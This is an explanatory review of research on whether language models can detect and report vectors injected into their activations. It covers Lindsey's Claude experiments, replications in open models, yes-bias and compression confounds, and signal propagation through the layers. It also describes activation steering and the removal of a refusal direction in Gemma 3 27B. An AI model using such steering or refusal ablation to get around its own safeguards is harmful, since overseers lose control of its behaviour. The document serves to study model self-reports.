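# Where a language model's internal anomaly signals become reports

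## What does it mean for an internal anomaly to be reported?

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text one word or piece of a word at a time. To produce each word, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, which users never see but researchers can record and alter while the model runs. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) added concepts to the activations of Claude models, which are made by his employer, the AI company Anthropic, and asked the models whether they detected an injected thought. Claude sometimes answered yes and named the concept, although nothing in the text revealed it. Anthropic first put the work online in October 2025, and several groups have since repeated and analyzed the experiment in models whose weights are public.

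When researchers add a vector at one layer of a language model, the model sometimes outputs the word "yes" many layers later. Somewhere in between, the disturbance produces a statement about a disturbance. Where this happens, and why it usually doesn't, are questions about mechanism. "Detect", "report" and "introspection" refer here to functions, and Lindsey expressly leaves aside whether AI systems have anything like subjective experience.

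### How a transformer arrives at a word

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives a widely used description of how they work. The model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Each vector then passes through a stack of layers (GPT-3 has 96), and each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. The running sum of a token's starting vector and everything the layers have added so far is called the residual stream. In large models it can have tens of thousands of dimensions. The residual stream does no computing itself, and layers pass information to one another only through it.

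A layer has two parts. The first is a set of attention heads, which move information between positions. Each head computes a query vector for the current position, and a key vector and a value vector for that position and each earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the more of the corresponding value the head adds to the current position's residual stream. The second part is an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works within one position. It feeds the position's vector through many simple nonlinear units, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions, and adds a weighted sum of their outputs back to the stream. The MLP has access to other positions only through what attention heads have already brought in.

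The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows, so the software stores them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them. In experiments with injected vectors, any changes an injection made to the keys and values at an earlier position therefore remain available to later positions, even after the researcher stops injecting the vector.

After the last layer, an output matrix converts the final vector into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. If someone asks the model a yes-or-no question, its answer depends largely on the yes-no logit difference, which is the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no" at the position where the answer begins.

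Elhage and colleagues conclude that information persists in the residual stream unless a later layer actively deletes it, because each layer adds to the stream rather than overwriting it. They also saw hints that some attention heads and MLP units delete information by adding the negative of what an earlier layer wrote. Their own analysis covered toy models with at most two layers and no MLPs. Larger models share this additive structure by design, but how much deletion happens in a sixty-layer network has to be measured.

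### Adding a concept to the activations

To inject a concept, a researcher first needs a vector that stands for it. Lindsey gave the model the request "Tell me about bread.", recorded the residual stream at one layer on the last token before the reply, and subtracted the average recording for 100 other words put into the same sentence. What remains is, roughly, whatever is particular to bread. This is a concept vector, also called a steering vector, because adding it during normal use pushes a model to talk about the concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, write the injection itself as

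h′ = h + αv,

where h is the residual stream at the chosen layer, v the concept vector and α the strength.

Take a stream with three dimensions instead of several thousand. Suppose the recording for bread is (2, 1, 0.5) and the average for the other words is (1, 1, 1.5). The concept vector is the difference, v = (1, 0, −1). Later the model is processing some unrelated question, and its residual stream at one position is h = (0.5, 2, 1). Injection with strength 2 gives

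h′ = (0.5, 2, 1) + 2 × (1, 0, −1) = (2.5, 2, −1).

The text is unchanged, but every later layer now receives (2.5, 2, −1) instead of (0.5, 2, 1). Researchers compare this injected run with a clean run, which uses the same prompt without the added vector. Any difference between the two runs must come from the vector.

The strength α is not comparable across papers. Lindsey multiplies the raw difference vector by α, as do Lederman and Mahowald. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, first rescale the concept vector to the length of the residual stream it is added to, so their α is a proportion of that length.

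### Lindsey's injected-thought experiment

In the prompt, the writer identifies as an interpretability researcher who can inject "thoughts" into the model's mind and will do so on half of the trials. After a prewritten "Ok." from the assistant, the writer asks, "Do you detect an injected thought? If so, what is the injected thought about?" Lindsey began the injection just before the words "Trial 1" and continued it throughout the reply. He used 50 concept words, including dust, poetry, secrecy, algorithms and bread, at four strengths (1, 2, 4 and 8) and at layers spread over the depth of each network, with 50 trials for every combination.

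Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the replies. To count as a success, a reply had to be coherent, claim a detection, name the right concept, and make the claim before or together with the first mention of the concept. By this standard, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models Lindsey tested, succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. This figure doesn't show how often the model noticed something but named the wrong concept. It also depends on a language model's grading of free text, which Zou and colleagues consider a possible source of error. In their own task, they take the answer directly from the logits.

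In 100 trials with no injection, Lindsey found no false positives in any of the production models. Without this result, the 20 per cent detection rate would mean little. Some variants that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals did claim an injection when there was none. Base models, which have had no training as assistants, did so fairly often and showed no net ability to detect injections.

Success in Opus 4.1 depended heavily on the injection layer, peaking about two thirds of the way through the network. Lindsey took each concept vector from the same layer where he injected it, so the peak reflects where the model represents concepts well as much as where it processes them usefully. The answer must form at a later layer than the injection, but this experiment doesn't show how much later.

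Most trials failed. At low strength, the model usually denied that anything had been injected. At high strength, it lost track of the task, and with "dust" injected it described a speck of dust as if one were present. Other failures fell in between. With the "ocean" vector added, the model once replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." In another trial, it denied any injection, described its mental state as its "typical amphitheaters", and then corrected itself and reported an injection.

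Lindsey proposes four conditions under which such a reply would show introspective awareness.

- Accuracy: the description of the internal state is true.
- Grounding: the description depends causally on the state, so that a different state would have produced a different description. A model that correctly calls itself a transformer because its training taught it to say so fails here.
- Internality: the influence runs inside the network and does not pass through words the model has already written. The amphitheaters reply fails, since the model could have inferred the injection from its own strange sentence.
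- Metacognitive representation: the network represents the fact that it is in the state before or while it reports it, and does not merely translate the state into a word.

Injection covers the first two conditions fairly well, because the experimenter knows what he added and can remove it. The rule that the model must claim detection first covers much of the third. Lindsey says he has only indirect evidence for the fourth, and the search for a mechanism depends on that condition. His example of a model that fails it is one that someone stimulates towards the word "love" and then asks what it is thinking about. The model begins "I am thinking about" and continues with "love" because of the stimulation, without recognizing anything about its own state.

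### Detecting that something happened and naming it

The love example separates detection, which is claiming that something was injected or is unusual, from identification, which is naming the concept. Lindsey's 20% figure combines the two, though they pose very different problems for a network.

If the injection into the earlier three-dimensional stream takes place after the last layer, only the output matrix remains. (Real models rescale the vector first, which this example omits.) Suppose the matrix's row for "bread" is (1, 0, −0.5), its row for "yes" is (0, 1, 0) and its row for "no" is (0, 1.5, 0). A token's logit is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of its row and the stream. In the clean run, the logits are 0 for "bread", 2 for "yes" and 3 for "no". In the injected run, the logit for "bread" rises to 3 and the other two are unchanged. Multiplication alone has made "bread" much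 more likely, while the "yes" logit minus the "no" logit is −1 in both runs.

A late injection of "bread" can put "bread" into the output without further processing by the network. There is no similar shortcut to the answer "yes, you injected something". Some component has to compute whether the current state fits its context, and the result has to reach the answer. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on detection for this reason.

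In the toy case, an MLP unit could do it. The unit would output nothing while the third coordinate is positive, as it is in the clean run, and subtract 3 from the second coordinate when the third turns negative. The injected stream would then become (2.5, −1, −1), and "yes" would score −1, ahead of "no" at −1.5. This crude anomaly detector would miss any concept that pushes the third coordinate upwards, and it would give false alarms in every prompt where a negative value is normal. Lindsey suggests anomaly detection as a possible mechanism and raises a similar difficulty. One MLP layer could devote a unit to each suspicious direction, but what counts as normal changes with the prompt, so he concludes that the real mechanism must be more elaborate. He did not trace that mechanism. Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025), a summary for general readers, also describes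 the mechanism as unknown and anomaly detection as a guess.

Lindsey tested whether detection is just a by-product of naming. A model with a strong push towards "bread" might claim a detection simply because that is the easiest way to start talking about bread. Lindsey therefore added a line to the prompt inviting the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, so that answering "no" led to bread just as easily. Opus 4.1 still detected injections in 18% of 50 trials.

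Lederman and Mahowald further separated detecting an injected concept from naming it, testing 821 concepts in two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Neither model gave a false positive in runs without an injection (30 for Qwen, 50 for Llama). At the best injection layer, Qwen claimed a detection in 53.9% of coherent replies, but its rate of correct naming was at most 13.9% at any layer. For Llama, the two figures were 31.7% and 12.9%. In the 4,733 cases where Qwen claimed a detection but named a specific wrong concept, it named "apple" 74.8% of the time, regardless of which concept was injected. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess.

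Lederman and Mahowald also tried to change detection and naming independently, because a pattern of default guesses doesn't prove that the two use separate mechanisms. When they replaced the assistant's "Ok." with the name of the concept about to be injected, correct naming improved more than detection did at every layer. When they injected the vector only during the prompt and not during Qwen's reply, detection hardly changed, but mentions of the concept fell sharply for injections in the middle and later layers. Correct names also tended to come later in the reply than wrong ones. These results fit a signal that carries little information beyond "something is off", with ordinary steering producing the name afterwards.

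There is some evidence on the other side. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, tested a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model under 24 different prompts and found that prompts which improved detection also tended to improve identification (a correlation of 0.68). They suggest that the two draw on a common capacity in that model. In two larger models the correlation was weak and not significant. Lederman and Mahowald object that a design of this kind cannot tell recognition of a concept from the mere extra probability that steering gives to its name, which seems right, and the safer course is to measure the two separately. Macar and colleagues do so with four rates:

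| Rate | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Detection rate | injected runs in which the model claims a detection |
| False positive rate | clean runs in which it claims one |
| Introspection rate | injected runs with both a detection and the right name |
| Forced identification rate | injected runs with the right name after the researchers have already written "Yes, I detect an injected thought" into the reply |

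A detection rate means something only by comparison with the false positive rate. A model that answers "yes" to everything detects every injection.

### Three links from disturbance to answer

A detection can meet Lindsey's criteria only if three things happen inside the network. The disturbance has to persist from the injection layer to wherever the network uses it, some component has to register it as unusual, and some component has to turn that signal into the answer. A failure at any of these steps can produce a denial, and the reply alone seldom shows which step failed.

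Persistence is the easiest to establish. Researchers can subtract the clean run's residual stream from the injected run's at each later layer to see what remains. The ocean reply shows persistence without such tools, because the concept was strong enough to shape the sentence that denied it. Token position matters as well as layer depth. Lindsey kept the vector on during the reply, so the disturbance was present where the answer formed. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues added theirs only while the model processed an earlier turn of the conversation, removed it, and then asked. When the prompt included a document on how a model might access its earlier states, the probability of "yes" was 39.9% after an injection and 0.8% without one. The injection could affect that answer only through cached keys and values, which attention heads had to pick up. Persistence alone proves little, because the network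 may never use a difference that a researcher can read from its activations.

Showing registration would also require finding a component whose activity differs between injected and clean runs, whether the injected concept is bread, dust or justice, and does not change when the word "bread" simply occurs in the text. A component that responds only to bread is part of how the model represents bread. Even a component that meets both conditions would only show a correlation, since it might track the disturbance without affecting the model's answer.

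Testing whether a component converts the anomaly signal into an answer therefore requires intervention. If the component does this, putting its output from the clean run into the injected run should weaken or eliminate the "yes", and the reverse swap should make "yes" more likely in the clean run. These swaps are needed because, as Zou and colleagues point out, activations can contain information about an injection that does not show up in the answer. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found something close to this in their Qwen model, where the middle layers favoured "yes" far more than the output did.

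The injected vector itself can also invalidate the test. If the bread vector in the toy example were (1, −2, −1), the injected stream would be (2.5, −2, −1). "Yes" would score −2 and "no" −3, so the model would favour "yes" even though no component had detected anything.

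## Is the model reporting the injection, or only becoming likelier to say yes?

An injected vector that directly makes "yes" more likely is one case of a wider problem that Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, call causal bypassing. An intervention changes an internal state and also causes a true report of that state, but the report doesn't depend on the state. For example, fine-tuning a model to take risks may also teach it "I am risk-seeking" as a stored fact. The model would then describe its attitude to risk correctly, but it would give the same answer even if it were no longer risk-seeking.

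Naming the concept is clearly open to this problem, since a bread vector makes the model talk about bread anyway. Detection seemed safer to Morris and Plunkett because a vector for text in capital letters has nothing to do with the idea of injection. They saw no way for it to make the model claim an injection except through the changed state. After an objection in the discussion under their post, they added a note that detection might have the same problem.

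The objector imagines a playwright who will win $1,000 if he can work the word "aardvark" naturally into his play. He writes a scene in which a neuroscientist stimulates a patient's brain and asks whether the patient feels anything. The patient answers "yes", because he can then describe seeing an aardvark. A steered model might likewise say "yes" only because that leads to mentioning its concept. Lindsey responded to this objection with the prompt that let the model discuss any concept after a "no". Macar and colleagues also tried a prompt that rewards detection but penalizes any mention of a concept. Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-235B still detected injections at moderate rates with no false positives, so a push towards mentioning the concept is unlikely to explain their answers.

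There is a cruder possibility. The injection may raise "yes" relative to "no" whatever the question is.

### The same shift on a question about breathing underwater

Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, tested this in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. They told the model that they might inject a thought at a sentence such as "The door opens slowly", added a concept vector at that sentence's tokens, and asked for a YES or NO. They used ten concept vectors at 40 combinations of eight layers and five strengths.

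In clean runs, the yes-no logit difference was −3.96, so the model strongly favored "no". The researchers subtracted this baseline before scoring, so the score depended on how the injection moved the difference. With the vector added at layer 0 at strength 5, the adjusted detection accuracy was 97.3%, compared with 50% by chance.

Hahami and colleagues then injected the same vectors in the same way and asked factual questions whose answer is "no", such as "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?" At layer 0 and strength 5, the difference rose by 3.19 logits for the detection question and by 3.22 for the factual ones. Over all 40 combinations, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999 and differed by 0.01 logits on average. They call this a global logit shift and conclude that it accounts for all of the apparent detection. However, injections at layer 8 and later moved both kinds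 of question towards "no", by 0.1 to 0.4 logits on average.

The 97.3% also sounds more impressive than it is. If "yes" and "no" are the only possible answers and d is the yes-no logit difference, then

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

In the clean run, d = −3.96 and P(yes) is about 2%. In the injected run, d = −3.96 + 3.19 = −0.77, and P(yes) is about 32%. So even at the setting with the highest accuracy, the typical answer is "no". The adjusted score can count a run as a detection when the model would have denied the injection.

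The match between the two questions is surprisingly close. Answers to two unrelated questions would normally change somewhat differently under the same disturbance, and the other studies of this confound find looser agreement. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (Hahami, Sinha and Jain, 2026) reports the same correlation, but for the same model and the same 40 combinations, so this is not an independent check. For Llama 3.1 8B, the yes-no answers give no evidence of detection. Whether this holds for other models depends on how informative their control questions are.

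### Why equal shifts can look unequal

Lindsey ran such controls in Opus 4.1. He injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions that the model normally answers with "no", and found no increase in affirmative answers. But he counted answers, while Hahami and colleagues compared logits. The same logit shift can transform one answer and leave another practically unchanged, depending on where the question starts. Here is the shift of 3.19 applied to three questions, of which only the middle one has a measured baseline:

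| Difference in the clean run | P(yes) in the clean run | Difference after the shift | P(yes) after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| −12 | 0.0006% | −8.81 | 0.015% |
| −3.96 | 2% | −0.77 | 32% |
| 0 | 50% | 3.19 | 96% |

Before injection, the logit difference between "yes" and "no" for a question like "Is the Earth flat?" may well be around −12. If injection shifted the logits equally for every question, someone counting answers would see no change on this question and a large change on the detection question, and might conclude that injection affects only questions about injection. Lindsey's detection question also starts close to "no", since he found no false positives in 100 clean trials. But a question with a 1% chance of "yes" and one with a one-in-a-billion chance could both produce no "yes" answers in 100 trials. His control therefore rules out a bias strong enough to flip obvious answers,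 but not an equal shift in logits across questions.

Most of the control questions in Lederman and Mahowald's study are also weak tests of a bias toward "yes", because the models were probably too sure of the answers. They asked 20 questions with 750 injected runs each, and for most questions fewer than 1% of the answers were "yes". The exceptions tended to be questions a model might be unsure about. Llama 3.1 405B answered "yes" in 11.2% of injected runs when asked whether snakes have eyelids, and Qwen3-235B did so in 22.7% when asked whether it had a special interest in fruit, which may be related to its tendency to guess "apple".

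Lederman and Mahowald also wrote controls that resemble the detection prompt much more closely, and these did produce false claims. When they injected Qwen at layer 30 with strength 6, it reported being able to feel its hands in 29% of runs, and in 16.3% of coherent replies it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Its detection rates at these settings were higher, roughly 30 to 60%. But at many other layers, both models were about as likely to report an injection in another model, about which they had no evidence, as in themselves. They conclude that the prompt itself produces a yes-bias at those layers, which they exclude from their later experiments.

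An earlier version of the paper took the gap between first-person and third-person answers at the remaining layers as evidence that the model has direct access to its own state. A later version withdrew this reading after further tests. The third-person prompt was much longer because it contained a transcript. Putting the first-person question into an equally long prompt lowered detection to about the third-person level. With a short third-person prompt, claims about the other model became far more common, though often still less common than first-person claims.

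The paper's best answer to the probability problem is an analysis of the ratio of P(yes) to P(no). The logarithm of this ratio is the difference between the yes and no logits, so a shift is visible even when P(yes) starts low. The ratio was read from intermediate layers with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the residual stream at those layers. On ordinary factual questions, injection left the ratio at or below its clean-run level in most layers. On the detection question, injection raised it far above that level, even in runs where the model went on to deny an injection. The paper gives the rise as 10 to 1,000 times in one place and as a million to a trillion times in another, so its direction is more certain than its size. Hahami and colleagues found the opposite pattern in the much smaller Llama.

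Pearson-Vogel and colleagues asked two kinds of control question. On 24 questions with obvious answers, P(yes) moved by less than 0.2 percentage points. Their six questions about matters of opinion, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, are more useful controls because P(yes) starts near 50%, where a shift in logits changes the probability most. On the detection question, P(yes) rose from 0.8% to 39.9%, a shift of about 4.4 logits if the averages are representative. The same shift would raise P(yes) from 50% to nearly 99%. On the opinion questions it moved by at most 8 points, which rules out a uniform push towards "yes" in that model.

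Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found, however, that injection shifted the model's answers to four questions it often gets wrong, including the one about snakes' eyelids, by up to 25.8 points. Under several prompts, these answers shifted more than the answer to the detection question did. They suggest that injection may interact with uncertainty.

### Agreement or confusion

Godet (2025), in *Introspection or confusion?*, asked Mistral 22B and several smaller models whether they detected an injected thought, while adding a vector for capital letters at the last token. The control question was "Do you believe that 1+1=3?" The yes-no logit differences for the two questions followed the same pattern across layers and strengths. Both differences were rising at medium strength, but only the one for the detection question had crossed zero. The model therefore claimed a detection and still rejected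 the sum, which looks like introspection if only the answers are counted.

Godet's explanation is confusion. The yes-no difference averages about zero over all questions, so disrupting the model's processing tends to move a strongly negative difference back towards zero. A commenter repeated the test in Gemma 2 models with concept vectors made with Lindsey's method and got mixed results. The answers to the detection and control questions shifted together for some concepts but not for others. With "logic" in the 27-billion-parameter model, for example, the detection answer moved to "yes" while the yes-no difference for the control question stayed below its value without the injection.

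A forum study of 14 open models, *Introspection or entropy?*, develops the idea further. It covers the Gemma, Llama, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families and uses 50 concepts, seven layers per model and five strengths. The study's introspection score is

score = (shift on the detection question) − (shift on the factual question),

with both shifts in logits. The mean was +0.013, with a 95% interval from −0.138 to +0.163. But the models differed enormously. Qwen-1.7B scored +4.14 and Llama-3B +3.27, while OLMo-7B scored −2.79 and Qwen-32B −2.83. An average near zero over such results says little about any one model. The narrow interval can't describe uncertainty across models either, since those four scores alone would make it at least one logit wide on each side.

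The study's more important finding is that a question's yes-no difference before injection largely predicts its shift under injection. Questions that started with a firm "no" moved the most towards "yes". When the author reversed the questions, asking for instance whether the Earth is round, several models moved towards "no". The author concludes that injection shrinks the yes-no difference towards zero, making the model less certain of whatever it would otherwise have answered. The reversed results were noisy, however, with Mistral-123B moving towards "yes" on the factual questions and Qwen-14B becoming more likely to say that an injected trial was a control trial.

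If compression is real, it also makes the introspection score unreliable. Suppose an injection halves every difference. A detection question moves from −4 to −2, a shift of +2, and a factual question moves from −12 to −6, a shift of +6. The score is then 2 − 6 = −4 from compression alone. If the model also detected the injection and added 2 logits to "yes" on the detection question, the score would still be −2. The sign of the score therefore doesn't show whether the model detected the injection. For a fair comparison, the control question has to start from about the same difference as the detection question.

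The paper also includes a mismatch test, in which the prompt asked about an injected thought of one concept, such as oceans, and the vector was either for that concept or for an unrelated one, such as masquerades. No model moved significantly further towards "yes" when the concepts matched. A model that detects only that something is off, as Lederman and Mahowald describe, would give the same result, so the paper goes too far in taking it as evidence that the models have no internal representation of their state. The test does count against the aardvark explanation, under which an ocean vector should favour "yes" most when the question is about oceans.

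A researcher on the Pearson-Vogel et al. paper objected in the comments that the study kept the injection on while the model answered, which adds noise to the logits it measures. Pearson-Vogel et al. avoid this by ending the injection before the question begins.

### Two results for Llama 3.1 405B

Researchers disagree on whether the largest open Llama model shows the effect at all. Lederman and Mahowald's detection rate was 31.7% at the best layer and 4.3% at the worst, both for strengths 7 to 10. At lower strengths, the rate stayed below 25% at every layer, and at strength 11 the replies lost almost all coherence.

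A replication attempt posted on a forum had no successes in 400 injected trials and no false positives in 80 clean ones. Its author suspects that the ability comes from Anthropic's post-training at the scale of its largest models.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. The forum study applied Lindsey's full standard for success, which includes naming the injected concept correctly. Lederman and Mahowald counted detection even without correct naming, and their own rate of correct naming at layer 80 was only 0.7%, even with a lenient grader. At that rate, 400 trials would give about three successes if every reply were coherent, but at the higher strengths in the forum study the text was nonsense. The forum study also used only two concepts and a compressed 8-bit version of the model, and it injected at layers 70 to 100, while Lederman and Mahowald found that the model detected injections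 most often at layer 30.

So the forum result limits claims about late layers and about naming, but leaves detection at layer 30 untested. The evidence for detection at that layer is still weaker for Llama than for Qwen, because Lederman and Mahowald ran their controls about hands and cows only on Qwen.

### Questions that a yes-bias cannot answer

Researchers can avoid relying on a yes-or-no answer by asking the model where the injection occurred. In a task that Hahami, Sinha and Jain credit to Godet, the model sees several numbered sentences, and the researchers inject a concept vector at the tokens of one of them. The model then has to say which one. Hahami and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B ten sentences and began its reply with "Yes, I detect an injected thought. It is located in SENTENCE". They took its answer to be the number from 1 to 10 with the highest next-token logit. They moved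 the injection through all ten positions while keeping the sentences the same, so neither the content of a sentence nor a bias toward certain numbers could produce a high score.

A uniform push towards "yes" has no effect on this choice, and general confusion would lower accuracy to the 10% expected by chance. Accuracy reached 88% for injections at layer 2 and 76% at layer 3, both at strength 5. For injections at layer 11 and later, it was at chance or below.

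In a second task, the researchers injected the same concept into two sentences at different strengths and asked the model which injection was stronger. They then swapped the strengths and asked again, to cancel out any preference for one position. Accuracy reached 83% for strengths 3 and 7 at layer 3, where chance is 50%. It was lower for the closer pair of 3 and 5, and averaged 47% for injections at layers 15 to 30.

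These results come from the best of many settings, and the effect is narrow. Hahami and colleagues' fine-tuning paper reports peak accuracies for six Llama and Gemma models, with five sentences instead of ten. Llama 3B reached about 65% and Llama 8B about 88%, while Llama 1B never beat the 20% expected by chance. But averaged over layers and strengths in the ten-sentence version, Llama 8B scored only 16.8%, and its average on the strength comparison was 44.1%, below chance. Fine-tuning on the sentence task raised Llama 1B's average on that task from 9.6% to 60.6%. Its best average on the strength comparison, which the training did not include, was 52.2%, barely above chance.

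The tasks also require less than detection. The prompt states that one sentence contains an injection, so the model doesn't have to decide whether one occurred, though a version with a "none" option comes closer to requiring this. The model could succeed by picking the sentence that stands out most in its activations, without representing it as altered. Still, the sentence number it gives depends on the injection's position, which the text doesn't reveal, so information about the injection must reach the output. Hahami and colleagues found no sign of this information in the same model's yes-no answers when they injected at equally early layers. Llama 3.1 8B can therefore use the information to choose a sentence but not to decide whether an injection occurred.

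### Is there a single "yes" direction?

Macar and colleagues approached this question by studying the injected vectors. Gemma 3 27B detects some concepts far more often than others, perhaps simply because their vectors have a larger component along one direction in activation space that promotes "yes". If so, a search for a detection mechanism would find only that direction.

They divided 500 concepts into 242 successes, which the model detected in at least 32% of trials, and 258 failures. The average success vector minus the average failure vector gives the direction d (here scaled to length 1) that best represents the difference between the two groups' averages. They then split each concept vector v into two parts:

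v = (v · d) d + r.

Each concept vector is split into a part along d and a residual r, which contains everything else. If only the position along d mattered, replacing a success concept's part along d with a failure concept's should turn it into a failure, and swapping r should have no effect.

Swapping either the part along d or the residual between success and failure concepts changed detection rates. The rate for success concepts fell from 66.1% to 39.0% when they took the part along d from failure concepts, and to 44.4% when they took the residual instead. For failure concepts, the corresponding swaps raised the rate from 8.8% to 34.2% and 32.8%. The direction d carries some of the effect, but the rest of the vector carries about as much. A concept's position along d accounts for about 31% of the variation in detection rates.

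Another test uses opposite vectors. If the injection changed the yes-no difference only through a fixed direction w, adding v would change it by w · v and adding −v would change it by −(w · v), so at most one of the two could push towards "yes". Macar and colleagues took pairs of concepts A and B and injected A − B in some runs and B − A in others. Contrary to what a fixed linear push would allow, the model detected both vectors for 23.3% of 1,000 pairs of success concepts and 3.2% of 1,000 pairs of failure concepts.

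A disturbance that makes the model less sure of its "no" could make "yes" likelier whether the vector or its opposite is injected, because it compresses the model's preference for "no" towards zero. The opposite-vector test therefore doesn't rule out the confusion account. The base model's behaviour doesn't rule it out either. Before post-training, Gemma claimed a detection in 42.3% of clean runs and about 40% of injected ones. It seems unable to tell them apart, but its answers were already so close to even that compression would change almost nothing.

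### Which results survive

Compression can raise a negative yes-no difference only as far as zero, which means a 50% chance of "yes". Pearson-Vogel and colleagues define accuracy as the average of P(yes) in injected runs and P(no) in clean runs. Their best prompt for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen gave 84% accuracy. Since P(no) can't exceed 100%, P(yes) in injected runs must have averaged at least 68%. In Qwen2.5-72B, one prompt gave 88.6%, which requires at least 77%. These figures rule out pure compression, and the opinion questions count against a uniform push in the smaller model. However, the effect depends heavily on the prompt. In Llama 3.3 70B, the document that helped both Qwen models reduced accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, which is worse than guessing.

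Gemma 3 27B also passes the 50% mark. When Macar and colleagues removed a direction associated with refusals, its detection rate rose to 63.8%, with 7.3% false positives. Together with the tests for a single direction, this makes Gemma a reasonable place to look for components that respond to injections. Qwen3-235B is also a reasonable place to look, but only at the layers where it passes the third-person control. Even there, part of its detection rate may come from a tendency to affirm strange claims.

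Lindsey's result for Opus 4.1 is harder to judge. The model could be detecting injections, which would explain its 20% success rate without false positives. But injection may also make the model likelier to say yes to any question, with the control questions starting at too low a probability of yes for the increase to show. Logits would help distinguish these explanations, but Lindsey published only answer rates. For Llama 3.1 8B, a general shift toward yes can explain the yes-no result but not the model's ability to pick out the injected sentence.

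## What happens to an injected signal as it passes through the layers?

Llama 3.1 8B can pick out the altered sentence when researchers add the vector at layer 2, but not when they add it at layer 11 or later. Explaining this difference requires following the vector through the later layers.

### Three measures of what is left

Hahami and colleagues track three quantities. At a given layer and token, let r be the residual stream of the clean run and r′ that of the injected run. Let v be the injected vector and |r| the length of r.

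cosine similarity = (r′ · r) / (|r′| |r|)

norm ratio = |r′| / |r|

projection = (r′ − r) · v / |v|

The cosine similarity is 1 if both streams point in the same direction, and the norm ratio is 1 if they are equally long. The projection measures how much of the difference between the runs still lies along the injected vector. If later layers undid the injection completely, the cosine similarity and norm ratio would return to 1 and the projection would fall to 0.

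A falling projection doesn't prove that this has happened. In the earlier toy example, adding the bread vector (1, 0, −1) at strength 2 turned the stream (0.5, 2, 1) into (2.5, 2, −1). An MLP unit then responded to the negative third coordinate by subtracting 3 from the second. If one more layer cancels three quarters of the injected vector by adding (−1.5, 0, 1.5), and these layers add nothing in the clean run, the injected stream becomes (1, −1, 0.5). It then differs from the clean stream by (0.5, −3, −0.5).

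| Measure | Right after the injection | Two steps later |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.55 | −0.29 |
| Norm ratio | 1.46 | 0.65 |
| Projection | 2.83 | 0.71 |
| Length of the whole difference | 2.83 | 3.08 |

The projection has shrunk by three quarters, but the two runs are further apart than before. Nearly all of the difference now lies in the second coordinate, which is at a right angle to v and so doesn't affect the projection. This coordinate also determines the answer, with "yes" still scoring −1 and "no" −1.5. A component that detects an injection will usually write its result in a different direction from the injected vector, so the projection can miss the signal that matters for a report.

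Cosine similarity can rise with depth even when the difference between the runs stays the same, because the stream tends to grow. If later layers add (0, 20, 0) to both runs, the cosine similarity rises from its post-injection value of 0.55 to 0.99, although the difference is still (2, 0, −2). All three measures also cover only one token at a time, so they miss whatever attention heads have copied to other tokens.

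In Llama 3.1 8B, Hahami and colleagues found that the cosine similarity moves back towards 1 after the injection and the projection decays exponentially. They plot these curves without stating a rate, and conclude that the network actively weakens the disturbance. The decay suggests that the vector doesn't survive in its original form, but these measures can't show whether the network also loses the information.

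### Attention to the injected sentence

Hahami and colleagues also tested whether attention heads track the injection, using five sentences instead of ten. They injected at layer 2 with strength 6 and measured how each sentence's attention from the last prompt token changed from the clean run. A head counted as correct if the injected sentence gained the most attention, so guessing would be right 20% of the time.

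All 32 heads in layer 3, the first layer after the injection, were correct on every trial. Accuracy was 67% to 97% in layers 4 to 8 and averaged 37% in layers 20 to 31.

The perfect score in layer 3 shows only that every head shifted attention towards the injected tokens rather than away from them. In that layer, the injected tokens are the only ones that differ between the two runs, so the last token's query and the keys of the other four sentences are unchanged. A head's attention weights add up to 1, so if the injected sentence gains attention, all the others lose some and the head is correct. The disturbance was also large. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, estimate that strength 5 at this layer is about twice the length of a typical residual stream, which makes strength 6 about 2.4 times.

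The numbers for later layers are noisier. Heads in layers 0 to 2 run before the vector is added, so they should score about 20% by chance, but they scored 13%. The measure can therefore be several points off when there is nothing to track. Hahami and colleagues also report that 59% of the model's 1,024 heads scored above 20%, but many would do so by luck. The 37% average over the last twelve layers is better evidence that some tracking persists.

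Extra attention to the injected tokens doesn't necessarily lead to a report. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes a similar shift in Gemma 3 27B, where stronger injections draw more attention from the prompt's last token for several layers before the effect fades. But the shift looks much the same for the 20 concepts the model detects most often and the 20 it detects least often.

Hahami and colleagues propose that attention heads carry information about the altered sentence to the last token, and that later layers gradually turn it into a sentence number. According to the logit lens, this happens mostly between layers 4 and 20, while the disturbance decays. An injection at layer 2 leaves enough layers to form an answer, but one at layer 20 leaves too few and fades before it can affect the output.

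A shortage of remaining layers could explain why late injections fail, but decay probably doesn't. An injection at layer 2 passes through 29 more layers, while one at layer 20 passes through only 11. More of the late injection should therefore be left at the end, unless late layers weaken the disturbance much faster than early ones.

All of this evidence is correlational. Hahami and colleagues didn't disable the heads in layers 3 to 8 to see whether the model could still choose the right sentence.

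### Information the model doesn't report

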